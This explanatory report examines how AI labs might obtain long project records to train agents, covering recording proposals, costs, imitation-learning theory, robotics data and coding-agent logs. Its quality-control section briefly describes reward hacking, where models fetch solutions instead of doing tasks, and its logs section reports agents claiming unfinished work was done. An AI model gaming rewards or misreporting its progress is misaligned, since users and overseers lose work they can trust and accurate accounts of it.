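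These uploads capture a project's initial request and its final result. For the note-taking feature, OpenAI would receive the request for offline editing and the finished code, but no record of the work in between. The contractors were supposed to remove confidential details themselves, with the help of a ChatGPT-based tool. Lawyers who spoke to WIRED thought this relied too much on each contractor's judgment of what was confidential.

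### Kim's proposal for recording teams

The most detailed plan for commissioning project records comes from *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026), by the independent researcher Yelin Kim. Kim calls the missing material "triadic data", meaning synchronized recordings of at least two people and an AI system. Logs of one person talking to an AI leave out the conversations in which engineers decided what to ask for. In Kim's example, an engineer asks an agent to set up scheduling software in a new computing region. Colleagues recently changed the size of the cluster but didn't update the documentation. If the engineer has just come from the meeting about the change, the prompt will mention it and the agent will succeed. Otherwise the agent will follow the outdated documentation and fail, perhaps without anyone noticing. Someone reading only the log couldn't tell why the engineer did or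 didn't mention the change.

Kim proposes two products. For the first, a senior engineer works on a real bug or feature while software records the screen, the terminal and every event in the code editor. Within thirty minutes of finishing, the engineer watches the recording and explains what they were thinking, a method psychologists call stimulated recall. Talking aloud while working would capture the thoughts sooner, but it changes how people work. The buyer gets the recording, the explanation and the final code change, along with notes on each step between one test run and the next.

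Explaining work soon after recording it limits hindsight bias. If the engineer had recorded the morning of day 7 and explained it over lunch, the engineer would have said that the laptops' clocks were probably to blame, because that still seemed true at the time. But Kim intends this method mainly for tasks of one to four hours, with a minority of longer sessions.

The second product records projects that last one to three weeks. Four to six professionals, including engineers, a product manager, a designer and a data scientist, staff a fictional company with an invented product and customers. They work on a loosely specified assignment using ordinary chat, video meetings, design tools and GitHub, and the organisers record every channel. The recordings preserve the links between channels, so a reader could trace a code change back through a ticket and a design document to the argument that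 prompted it. Everyone consents in advance, and because the company is fictional, there are few trade secrets to remove.

A full project record would need both methods at once, with team members explaining their reasoning after each session for three weeks. Kim doesn't propose that, and it would take much of the team's time. Fictional companies have no real users, so the organisers would have to invent complaints like the ones that changed the note-taking team's goal on day 8. The professionals might also worry less about a lost paragraph if it belonged to no real user.

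Kim acknowledges that no training results support the proposal and lists findings that would count against it. Models trained on triadic data might do no better than models trained on ordinary human–AI logs, or the gains from fictional companies might not justify their cost. Agents might also keep improving as fast as they did in the previous year by practicing on checkable tasks, which would make expensive recordings less valuable. Agents have kept improving fast on METR's tasks. Kim's description of the problem was also somewhat out of date, since it cites METR's early finding that models succeed on fewer than 10% of tasks longer than four hours. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about twelve hours.

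Kim writes that no public corpus captures how senior engineers handle context at scale. Some smaller datasets span weeks. Negara's recordings average about 69 hours per developer but don't include the reasons for the edits, and ScholaWrite covers only the writing of papers.

### What a thousand project records would cost

Kim estimates that a four-hour session with recall costs on the order of $1,000, or $250 per hour of recorded work. At that rate, longer projects would cost the following amounts.

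| Recorded work | Hours | Cost of one | Cost of a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session with recall | 4 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| The note-taking feature | 120 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| A four-week solo project | 160 | $40,000 | $40 million |
| Five people for two weeks | 400 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Six people for three weeks | 720 | $180,000 | $180 million |

The rate is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the true figures could easily be two or three times higher or lower. An employer that records work it already pays for would spend much less, since the extra cost is mainly for equipment, workers' time spent recalling what they did, and removing private details. Existing records are also far cheaper to buy, but they lack the explanations.

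A frontier lab can afford a thousand records. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about $49 million a day, which is more than a thousand four-week solo projects would cost. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on RL environments would pay for 25,000 such projects.

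The $40,000 cost of recording a person doing a month-long project also looks less extravagant when compared with what a lab might spend on computing to train a model on the same project with RL. By Mechanize's formula, that computing would cost about $38,000 if each attempt took eight million tokens and the lab ran 64 attempts in each of five training runs.

It's harder to say how many records a lab would need. A model-training team told 虎嗅网 that 10,000 to 100,000 good enough examples can make a model quite strong in one specialised field. If each example were a four-week project, that would cost $400 million to $4 billion per field, a large expense even for a large lab. But the team was probably thinking of much shorter examples. A long project contains many decisions, so a few hundred might be more useful than you'd expect from their number.

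Kim suggests starting with fewer than ten fictional-company projects and letting a lab decide whether to continue. Ten would cost about $1 million. But Kim also wants sellers to show how scores change as the training data grows from 1,000 items to 50,000. If each item is a whole team project, even 1,000 items would cost $100 million. A pilot could show that the method produces usable records, but it would probably be too small to show that models learn much from them.

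### Checking the work

Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts easier to hire than to manage. Several called quality control the main limit on growth. The worst problem with environments is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model fixing a bug may look up the solution, or open a later version of the code that contains the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing. One lab researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to hastily build copies of websites that are too buggy to use.

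Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that much of the research into training data depends on. A check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese labs have become stricter buyers, comparing models trained with and without a supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data is very poor.

Contractors paid to record their work may secretly let an AI do it. A researcher at a newer lab asked Barber and Denain how anyone can be sure that contractors aren't "just using LLMs". 虎嗅网 mentions unconfirmed reports of suppliers getting experts to vouch for AI-generated data. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how common this is. It may do little harm to a graded task, because the grader can still be sound, but it defeats the purpose of a recorded demonstration, since the buyer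 would be paying $250 an hour for a trajectory that a model could have generated for a few dollars.

Screen recording would catch a contractor who pastes from a chatbot, but not one who reads suggestions off a phone. Stimulated recall makes cheating harder, because the contractor has to watch the recording and explain each choice. Kim would also check that the editor events, audio and explanation agree. Kim's design avoids part of the problem by openly including an AI agent, so the recording shows when people accept or overrule its suggestions.

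The way buyers pay could distort the recordings too. If they pay for each accepted piece, a contractor has a reason to solve the problem privately first and then record a clean run. A reviewer might even prefer the clean version, because the engineer's lost day would look like poor work. But a clean run would leave out the part most useful for teaching a model to run projects. Paying by the hour removes this incentive but gives people no reason to hurry. A buyer would probably have to pay by the hour and tell reviewers to accept honest mistakes.

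In Kim's strictest test of a finished dataset, the seller predicts before delivery how much it will raise a model's scores, and the buyer then trains on the data to check. Kim thinks a good seller should come within one or two percentage points. That is hard for short coding tasks, and for project records there is no obvious benchmark on which to predict scores.

### Patel: needing the data is a bad sign

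In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that these purchases count against AGI arriving soon, where AGI means AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He reasons that people learn on the job, without rehearsing every program they might ever have to use. If models will soon do the same, training them in advance to use a browser or build spreadsheets is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close.

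Patel illustrates this with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thinks this misses what makes human workers valuable, which is that they can learn such things from a few remarks by a colleague. The next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody wants to build a new training pipeline for every small judgment in every workplace.

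One objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model relearn it for each customer. Patel agrees about common tools such as browsers, but says people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Similarly, Mercor's chief executive, Foody, writes that an agent needs to know how professionals do a task and how a particular company does it, and offers to supply both.

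Another objection is that labs need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, and infers that the labs expect their models to keep generalising poorly. That inference is weak, since a lab may buy PowerPoint tasks simply because its customers make slides and will pay for help this year.

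A reader who replied to Patel gives a better answer, suggesting that agents trained in sufficiently varied environments might become good at handling unfamiliar situations in general, taking notes as they go. Even if a model needs a thousand times as much data as a person, thousands of copies could gather it in parallel and pool what they learn, and so pick up new jobs faster than people do. The reader grants that this fails for skills such as winning a war, because there are too few wars for the copies to learn from. Software projects are more like office jobs, since many copies can work on them in parallel, although a wrong decision may take weeks to show its effects.

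Patel's observation that models learn little on the job matters more for project records than his forecast does. If it is correct, a model trained on a thousand recordings will have seen how other teams noticed failing designs, but it would still need to learn during the project what the note-taking team found out in its first week.

### Greenblatt: better environments keep the trend going

Greenblatt was responding to people who argued that labs had so far trained on poor environments, and that progress would jump once they obtained good ones. He expected better environments to matter a great deal, but not to push progress above its existing trend. He thought they had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so continued improvement was part of the trend. Steady progress comes from a series of advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people making them,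 and it would slow without the next one.

Greenblatt argues that even if labs have only just started to take environments seriously, the net gain from doing so would be modest, because the people and money would come from other work that was nearly as useful. He still expected spending to rise. A lab that spent 5% of a $20 billion budget on environments could buy a million at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

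Another reply is that AI will soon build its own environments, which could make progress self-reinforcing. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, with AI first helping people to build mediocre ones. He guessed that AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build good new environments mostly unaided, and that this was perhaps three years away. That estimate now looks too long. If today's 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about ten hours at 80%, the 80% horizon would reach 24 hours in four or five months at the recent pace.

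Greenblatt's broader forecast also looks too slow. He extrapolated the trend to predict that in about three years, agents would complete half of month-long tasks that are self-contained and easily checked. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, that means the length of tasks agents can complete half the time would double roughly every six months, but it now doubles every 3.6 months. Progress sped up while labs were spending heavily on environments, but environments may not have caused the speedup, since labs were also adding computing power, improving pre-training and using AI for more of their own research.

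The same reasoning applies to the claim that missing project records will slow agents down. If labs keep the trend going by buying whatever their models lack, a shortage they can relieve for less than the cost of a day's computing is unlikely to stop them. But Greenblatt's trend concerns tasks that are easy to check. Commissioned records would be most valuable for projects whose success nobody can check quickly, and labs would also struggle to judge the quality of those records.

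## What robotics and self-driving show about costly demonstrations

No lab has published results from training an agent on thousands of commissioned project records, but robotics companies have bought demonstrations in bulk for years because they had nothing else to train on. In 2024 Epoch AI put the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens, a thousand times what GPT-3 was trained on. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that robotics has no equivalent stock of data. Plenty of videos show people folding shirts, but they don't include the motor commands a robot needs, which nobody had a reason to record.

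The traditional way to collect robot training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. A model then learns to predict the next movement from the images. The data fit the robot exactly, but every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, so delicate work tends to go badly. Potter believes that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

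### How copying errors build up

Imitation has a weakness that gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has learned from an expert's recordings and picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation like those in the recordings. The task has T steps. After its first mistake, the model may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case all its later actions are wrong too. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

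Σ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. This grows with the square of the length, so doubling a task roughly quadruples the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit as εT² and cite problems where the cost really does grow that fast.

They also proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model first learns from recordings of the expert and then attempts the task itself. The expert says what to do in each situation the model got into. The researchers add these answers to the data, retrain the model and repeat, so the model gradually learns what to do after its own mistakes. The extra cost is then at most about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

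The table shows the expected number of spoiled steps when the model makes one mistake per thousand steps.

| Steps in the task | The model never recovers | Each mistake costs ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 4,008 | 50 |

(The middle column uses the exact worst case, because the formula above ignores the fact that a model can't spoil more steps than the task has.)

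The note-taking feature would be near the bottom of the table. If each of the engineer's 700 or so test runs came with about six other actions, the project took roughly 5,000 steps. To spoil at most 1% of those steps, a model that never recovers from a mistake could make only one in 250,000 steps, while a model that recovers within ten steps could make one in 1,000.

DAgger's guarantee has conditions that a long project would often break. The error rate ε is now measured in the situations the model's own actions lead to, which may be harder than the expert's. Mistakes also have to be quick to repair. If a bad design on day 2 sets the project back a week, u is so large that most of the benefit disappears. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly with uT, so a project with 5,000 steps and u = 10 would need on the order of 50,000 rounds. In practice far fewer may be enough,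 but in each round an engineer would have to read days of an agent's work before saying what it should do next. Users who correct an agent during ordinary work provide some of this feedback for free.

The quadratic result is also less general than it looks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copying with the −log p penalty that language models already use. Over a whole demonstration, these penalties add up to −log of the probability that the model would produce the entire sequence. Let δ be the chance that the model departs from the expert at any point. If every departure ruins the whole task, the cost is at most δT. The researchers show that δ shrinks roughly as

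δ ≈ log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of different ways of behaving that the model could have learned. Length doesn't appear in this formula, because a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. The cost therefore grows with T instead of T², and without further assumptions, DAgger-style corrections can't improve on that. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the researchers scaled the scores so that length made no difference to the maximum, copying was no worse on longer tasks.

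This result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the model can behave exactly as the expert does. Engineers are less consistent than that, and when experts vary, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are repairable. The model's input must also include whatever the expert reacted to, such as the remark in the meeting on day 8. Even in the favourable case, n counts complete demonstrations, so halving the expected loss takes twice as many complete projects.

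The measured failure rate of today's agents falls as a task goes on. In the theory's worst case, compounding errors would tend to make it rise, so agents evidently repair many of their own mistakes. The theory is therefore a better argument for recording recoveries from mistakes than for recording as many projects as possible.

### Driving data and its limits

Self-driving companies found that copying human drivers wasn't enough, even with a lot of data. In 2018 Waymo researchers described ChauffeurNet, a network that learned from 30 million examples of human driving, or about 60 days of continuous driving. When trained only to copy, it couldn't handle complex situations, and in simulation it could get stuck behind a parked car or hit it. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings hardly ever showed how to get back. The researchers altered the recordings to put the car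 slightly off course and trained the network to return. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

Making up mistakes gave ChauffeurNet some of the benefit of DAgger without an expert to answer questions, because the right response to being half a metre off course is obvious. Someone could also add made-up mistakes to a project record, but an engineer would have to work out the right response to each.

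A later Waymo study (2022) combined imitation with RL, using simple rewards and data from over 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered, and adding RL reduced failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%. Developers now commonly use recorded driving to teach normal behaviour, simulators to replay rare events with variations, and RL to train the model on those events. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, adds that Waymo relies on conventional engineering and on people who guide the cars remotely when something unfamiliar happens.

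Most recordings of driving cost little extra, because the cars are on the road anyway. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software. Goldberg calls this a "data flywheel", in which working machines collect data that improves them and lets them take on related work.

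A driving model learns very little from much of the mileage. In Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a record of a discussion among Chinese robotics specialists, Peng Pai of the robotics company COWA says that 100 kilometres on a nearly empty road may add almost no information. A single plastic bag at a market crossing in the morning rush may add more, because cameras and laser sensors can give conflicting readings of whether it is an obstacle. Project records probably have the same problem. The engineer's fifteen days might contain perhaps three or four moments that a capable model couldn't have predicted.

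### From steering robots to filming people

Robotics companies have largely stopped collecting their data one teleoperated robot at a time. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, with another 10,000 arriving each week. The company later explained that the pre-training data came entirely from people wearing cheap recording devices, not from robots. A year later, NVIDIA published 100,000 hours of first-person video with hand and head tracking, taken from an internal collection ten times as large (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Lightwheel, a robot-data company, had already released 100,000 hours of its own (Paxton, 2026, *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*).

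| Collection | Hours | What it records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reported teleoperation dataset, August 2025 | about 9,000 (one year) | People steering robots | Goldberg |
| Ambi Robotics | 200,000 | Robots sorting packages | Goldberg |
| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | People wearing devices | Generalist |
| Pre-training data for NVIDIA's GR00T 2, November 2026 | 403,000 | First-person video of people | 虎嗅网 |
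| | 10,000 | People using handheld grippers | |
| | 23,500 | People steering robots | |
| NVIDIA's internal collection, November 2026 | 1,000,000 | Tracked first-person video | O’Shei |

Filming people is cheap. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a startup, Memories.ai, that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work and says its customers include three frontier AI labs. Capturing an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan ($14), an unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk, but preparing it for training costs another 500 to 700 yuan ($70 to $100), according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). At those prices, a million hours would cost around $100 million. No comparable price for teleoperation is public, but it must be higher because teleoperation also requires a robot.

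The footage doesn't include the forces and motor limits of any particular robot, so it has to be translated into actions the robot can perform. The best-documented attempt is *EgoScale*, in which Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, using software to estimate wrist and finger movements. They then trained it on recordings of similar tasks in matching scenes, about 50 hours performed by people and 4 hours by a teleoperated robot. Finally, they gave the robot up to 100 demonstrations of each test task, such as drawing liquid into a syringe or separating one card from a deck.

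To measure the effect of scale, they left out the matched recordings and varied only the amount of video. The robot's average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 0.1 for each doubling. The score can't exceed 1, so it can keep rising at that rate for at most about three more doublings. The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the hours. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, also raises the question of how much of the gain depends on the robot having a very human-like hand.

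虎嗅网 reports that in a controlled comparison for GR00T 2, progress on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video grew. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that the finished model succeeded 71% of the time on 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Generalist reports a 99% success rate for its GEN-1 model on several simple tasks with about one hour of robot data each, while models without pre-training averaged 19%. These are companies' figures for tasks they chose, but the results suggest that a large amount of cheap, imperfect data can almost eliminate the need for expensive, exact data.

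### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view everything that a large vision-language model trains on. (Reading fifteen trillion tokens of text alone, at 240 words a minute without sleep, would take about 90,000 years.) The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of data and had taken almost a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset of matching length would take 100,000 years.

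He doubted that the obvious shortcuts would work. Simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but he thought software couldn't recover finger movements from it precisely enough. He recommended using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, and having them collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting 100 million packages.

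The pace Goldberg assumed is already out of date. Generalist's 10,000 hours a week add up to almost 60 years of recordings per year, and NVIDIA's million hours to 114 years. Goldberg's total is still nearly 900 times NVIDIA's, and human video counts towards his total only if it can replace robot data. EgoScale suggests that it partly can, even with noisy estimates of hand movements.

It's also doubtful that robots need as much data as language models. The specialists in Huxiu's discussion say that the industry's targets of a million hours or more mostly come from converting language models' token counts into time, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute them. The same criticism applies to the figure of 100,000 years. Generalist even declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data", but it sells models built on its data.

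More recently, results from general-purpose models have also challenged the estimate. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks, but took 18.56 seconds per decision. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with two robot arms. It isn't public how much robot data went into either model. Still, models built mainly for other purposes can now do a good part of what dedicated data collection was supposed to make possible, and the same could happen with project records.

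### Inferring actions from video

Some of the missing data already exists in a form that lacks only the actions. Millions of hours of screen recordings show people writing code or editing films, but don't include the keys they pressed. To fill these in, researchers train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from what the screen showed before and after it. In symbols, it estimates

p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

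where aₜ is the action at moment t and o₁ to o_T are all the frames of the video. An agent has the harder job of choosing aₜ from the frames up to t. If the letter K appears on the screen, the person almost certainly pressed K, so a model can learn to label actions from relatively few examples.

For its 2022 Video PreTraining project, OpenAI had contractors play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. A model trained on these recordings then labelled 70,000 hours of online video with the actions it inferred, and a second model learned to play by imitating the labelled video. This second model could chop wood and craft simple tools. It needed further training with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Reinforcement learning without the imitation made almost no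 progress.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* extends the method to ordinary computer use. The company paid contractors for 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings, trained a labelling model on them, and used it to label a collection of 11 million hours. Its agent, FDM-1, was trained on part of that collection to predict the next key press or mouse movement. FDM-1 did better on tests of clicking targets and handling menus when trained on the machine-labelled video than on the contractors' recordings. It improved more slowly on typing and verbal memory, which the company blames on errors in the labels.

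Smaller open versions also exist. *Generalist-IDM-1B*, from open-world-agents, was trained on 267 hours of play across 29 PC games. *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, from p(doom), infers key presses and clicks from ten screenshots covering about two seconds.

For project records, the method would simplify recording, since a plain screen recording would be enough to recover what an engineer typed. It would also make coding livestreams usable as training data. A programmer who builds an application in public over thirty evenings, talking throughout, leaves something close to a project record, including the wrong turns. But an inverse dynamics model recovers only actions that change the screen. From day 7, it could recover the engineer's opening of the clock settings, but not the engineer's first doubts about the design. FDM-1 also fits only about 1 hour and 40 minutes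 of video into a million tokens, so the 120 hours of work on the note-taking feature would take 72 million. The published tests are all far shorter than 120 hours.

### Where the comparison with projects fails

The reported record for robotics data rose from one year of recordings to more than a hundred years in about fifteen months, once companies accepted recordings of people in place of recordings of robots. That is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of demonstrations must last. A developer could also adapt EgoScale's recipe by training a model on large amounts of partial evidence, such as code histories and chat archives, and then on a few hundred complete project records that show how the pieces fit together. The difference between human and machine actions would be a smaller obstacle than in robotics, because an agent can type exactly what an engineer typed, whereas a robot's hand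 can't move exactly as a person's does.

But a robot demonstration usually lasts a few minutes. A million hours of recordings could hold 20 million three-minute demonstrations, but only about 8,300 software projects the size of the note-taking feature. Recording senior engineers also costs far more per hour than recording people folding laundry, which almost anybody can do.

Driving also yields its data as a by-product, and a car's sensors, unlike a company's archive, pick up nearly everything the driver reacted to.

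A bigger difference is how soon decisions show their results. A driver who brakes too late finds out within seconds. If a driving decision shows its result within ten seconds, 120 hours on the road contain over 43,000 results to learn from. The engineer's choice of design on day 2 produced one result, five days later. Such slow, sparse feedback makes it harder to tell which recorded decisions were good and harder to replace the recordings with RL.

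A model doesn't learn to run a long job from the robot recordings either. For longer tasks, according to 虎嗅网, a separate reasoning model makes the plan and checks progress, while GR00T 2 carries out the individual movements and corrects slips. With this setup, a robot tried to assemble each of three kinds of toy 100 times and succeeded 97 or 98 times with each. The robot learned to handle the parts from demonstrations, but the planning was done by a general-purpose model, the kind that project records are supposed to improve.

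## Logs of AI agents and their users at work

Like self-driving companies, AI companies can collect data as a by-product of ordinary use. Each time someone uses an agent, its software can log what happens at almost no extra cost. If people start running whole projects through agents, those logs could become the project records that nobody kept before.

### What a log contains and what it misses

A coding agent's log lists events in order, starting with the user's request. It includes the agent's tool calls, such as opening a file or running the tests, and the result of each. It also contains the agent's messages, sometimes its reasoning, and the user's replies, which may correct the agent or report that something is broken. An office agent's log is similar, with searches, drafts and spreadsheet edits as the tool calls, but nearly all the public evidence comes from coding.

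Agent logs record far more than Git does. If the engineer on the note-taking project had worked through an agent, the log for day 7 would include the vanished paragraph, the hours spent on the laptops' clocks and every test run. Logs also preserve plans that people rejected before anyone wrote code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. Only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls presented a finished plan, but a call of this kind was the last one in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

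A log doesn't record what people do away from the agent. A user who dislikes the result may say nothing and fix the code by hand. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The log showed that someone had resolved the problem in only 9.33% of these episodes.

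People also don't type out their reasons. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) is a dataset of what users were thinking during real conversations with AI. The thoughts averaged between 11 and 18 tokens, about as long as a typical message. The reason for a request may also come from a conversation the agent wasn't part of, which is Kim's main objection to relying on these logs. On day 8, a log would contain the instruction to put phones first, but not the complaints that prompted it.

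Work on one project is also spread across many logs. An engineer might start a new session each morning or switch between two agents. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) closely examined 20 pull requests and found that developers often gave Copilot the same issue several times to explore different solutions. Each attempt had its own log and pull request.

### Collections of real sessions

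Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that open data on conversations between people and coding agents is "starkly lacking". They argue that agents' usefulness now depends less on solving hard tasks alone than on understanding what people want and responding to correction. Standard tests score all of this only as a pass or a fail.

More data is now available. Baumann and colleagues published sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool from a company called Entire. These developers are an unusual sample, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own code repository. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) used sessions of GitHub's cloud agent. GitHub displays every such session on public repositories, so the study could include failed sessions and didn't need developers to sign up.

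Other collections are closed or incomplete. *TraceLab* (2026) followed 43 developers but removed their prompts and the agents' output before release. Microsoft researchers published only totals from their Copilot logs. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) reports statistics on users of JetBrains programming tools. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training on logs from the company's engineers.

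| Collection | Whose sessions | Conversations | Average user requests in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Developers who installed a logging tool | almost 18,000 | 13 |
| AgentLogs | Users of GitHub's cloud agent on public code | 363,624 | 1.7 |
| TraceLab | 43 developers | 4,265 | 9 |
| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot users | 13.5 million | 7 |
| Qwen team | Senior engineers at the company | 125,528 | 4 |
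| JetBrains | Users of its programming tools | 4,782 | 3 |

A few long conversations pull these averages up. Half of the JetBrains sessions contain a single user message, and 90% contain eight or fewer. In SWE-chat, the median stretch of work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The average SWE-chat session has about 110 tool calls, so about 45 sessions would match the roughly 5,000 steps of the note-taking project. Sessions that stay open for a long time don't necessarily contain much work. TraceLab found that agents spent most of that time waiting for the user.

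### Joining sessions and removing private details

To assemble a project record, a developer would group logs by user, repository and date, then use commits to work out which session produced which code. This is hard because one session can contribute to several commits, and several sessions can contribute to one. Baumann and colleagues could match only 47.7% of their sessions cleanly to committed code. AgentLogs already groups sessions by task and links them to a pull request, but it often lacks the comment thread that prompted a session. A three-week feature might consist of a dozen such tasks, which somebody would still have to group together.

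The logs also contain names, passwords and, at companies, secrets that the employer may have promised to keep. Baumann and colleagues ran one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to remove passwords and access keys. They didn't collect images, so when a user reports a bug by pasting a screenshot, the dataset includes the user's message but not the screenshot. TraceLab's stricter approach protects people better, but the data it leaves contains nothing for a model to imitate.

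### Judging whether the work succeeded

Agents' accounts of their success are unreliable. In 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues examined, the agent misreported the state of its work, for example by saying it had finished something when it hadn't. That share grew over time, even as problems of all kinds became less frequent.

Users rarely comment when an agent has done well and tend to go straight to the next request. In the Qwen team's data, 76.6% of user replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Instead of relying on replies, a developer can look at what happened to the work afterwards, such as whether the user kept the code.

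Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in a commit, up from 44.3% in the first version of their dataset five months earlier. Users had deleted most of the rest. But users may keep code because they haven't checked it. When an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% when the user and agent shared the writing. Yet the commits written almost entirely by agents introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes the general problem of users who don't notice an AI's mistakes and may even thank it for its help.

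Following the code for longer would catch some of these mistakes, but the results depend heavily on how researchers measure survival. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 analyses on 854,139 lines of code. They tested whether people modify code from Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised, sooner than code written by humans. Of the 22 analyses that compared code across repositories, 15 indicated that they do if each line counts as independent evidence. Only three did after allowing for the similarity of lines in the same repository, no more than the researchers got by shuffling the labels at random. Results for supervised agents, mostly Copilot, were more consistent and suggested that their code lasts longer than human code. These are averages over thousands of pull requests, so survival must be a much noisier guide to whether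 a single session went well.

In the note-taking project, the first design would count as a success on day 6 and a failure on day 9. If a developer used the day 9 result to label the logs, the model would learn to avoid four days of competent programming along with the one bad decision that caused the failure.

### Choosing which steps to imitate

The Qwen team got a finer signal by using a language model to label each user reply as approval of the agent's previous response, criticism of it or neither. The team then compared ways of training on the labelled logs.

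The simplest method was to imitate everything but multiply each token's usual −log p penalty by a weight of 1.2 for responses users approved of and 1.0 for neutral ones. The team tried several weights for criticised responses and averaged the scores on three sets of bug-fixing tasks.

| Weight on criticised responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (leave them out) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
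| 1.0 (plain imitation, with every weight at 1.0) | 41.8% |

Leaving out the criticised responses was worse than copying them all. One likely reason is that a criticised response may contain thirty sensible actions and one mistake. Leaving out every conversation that ended in failure didn't help much either.

A second method worked better. For each response S, it compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original:

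r(S) = Σ (log p_new − log p_old)

The sum runs over the tokens in the response. Training raises r for responses that users approved of and lowers it for those they criticised, while the model continues to imitate the neutral ones. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8%, and the score on an internal company test rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

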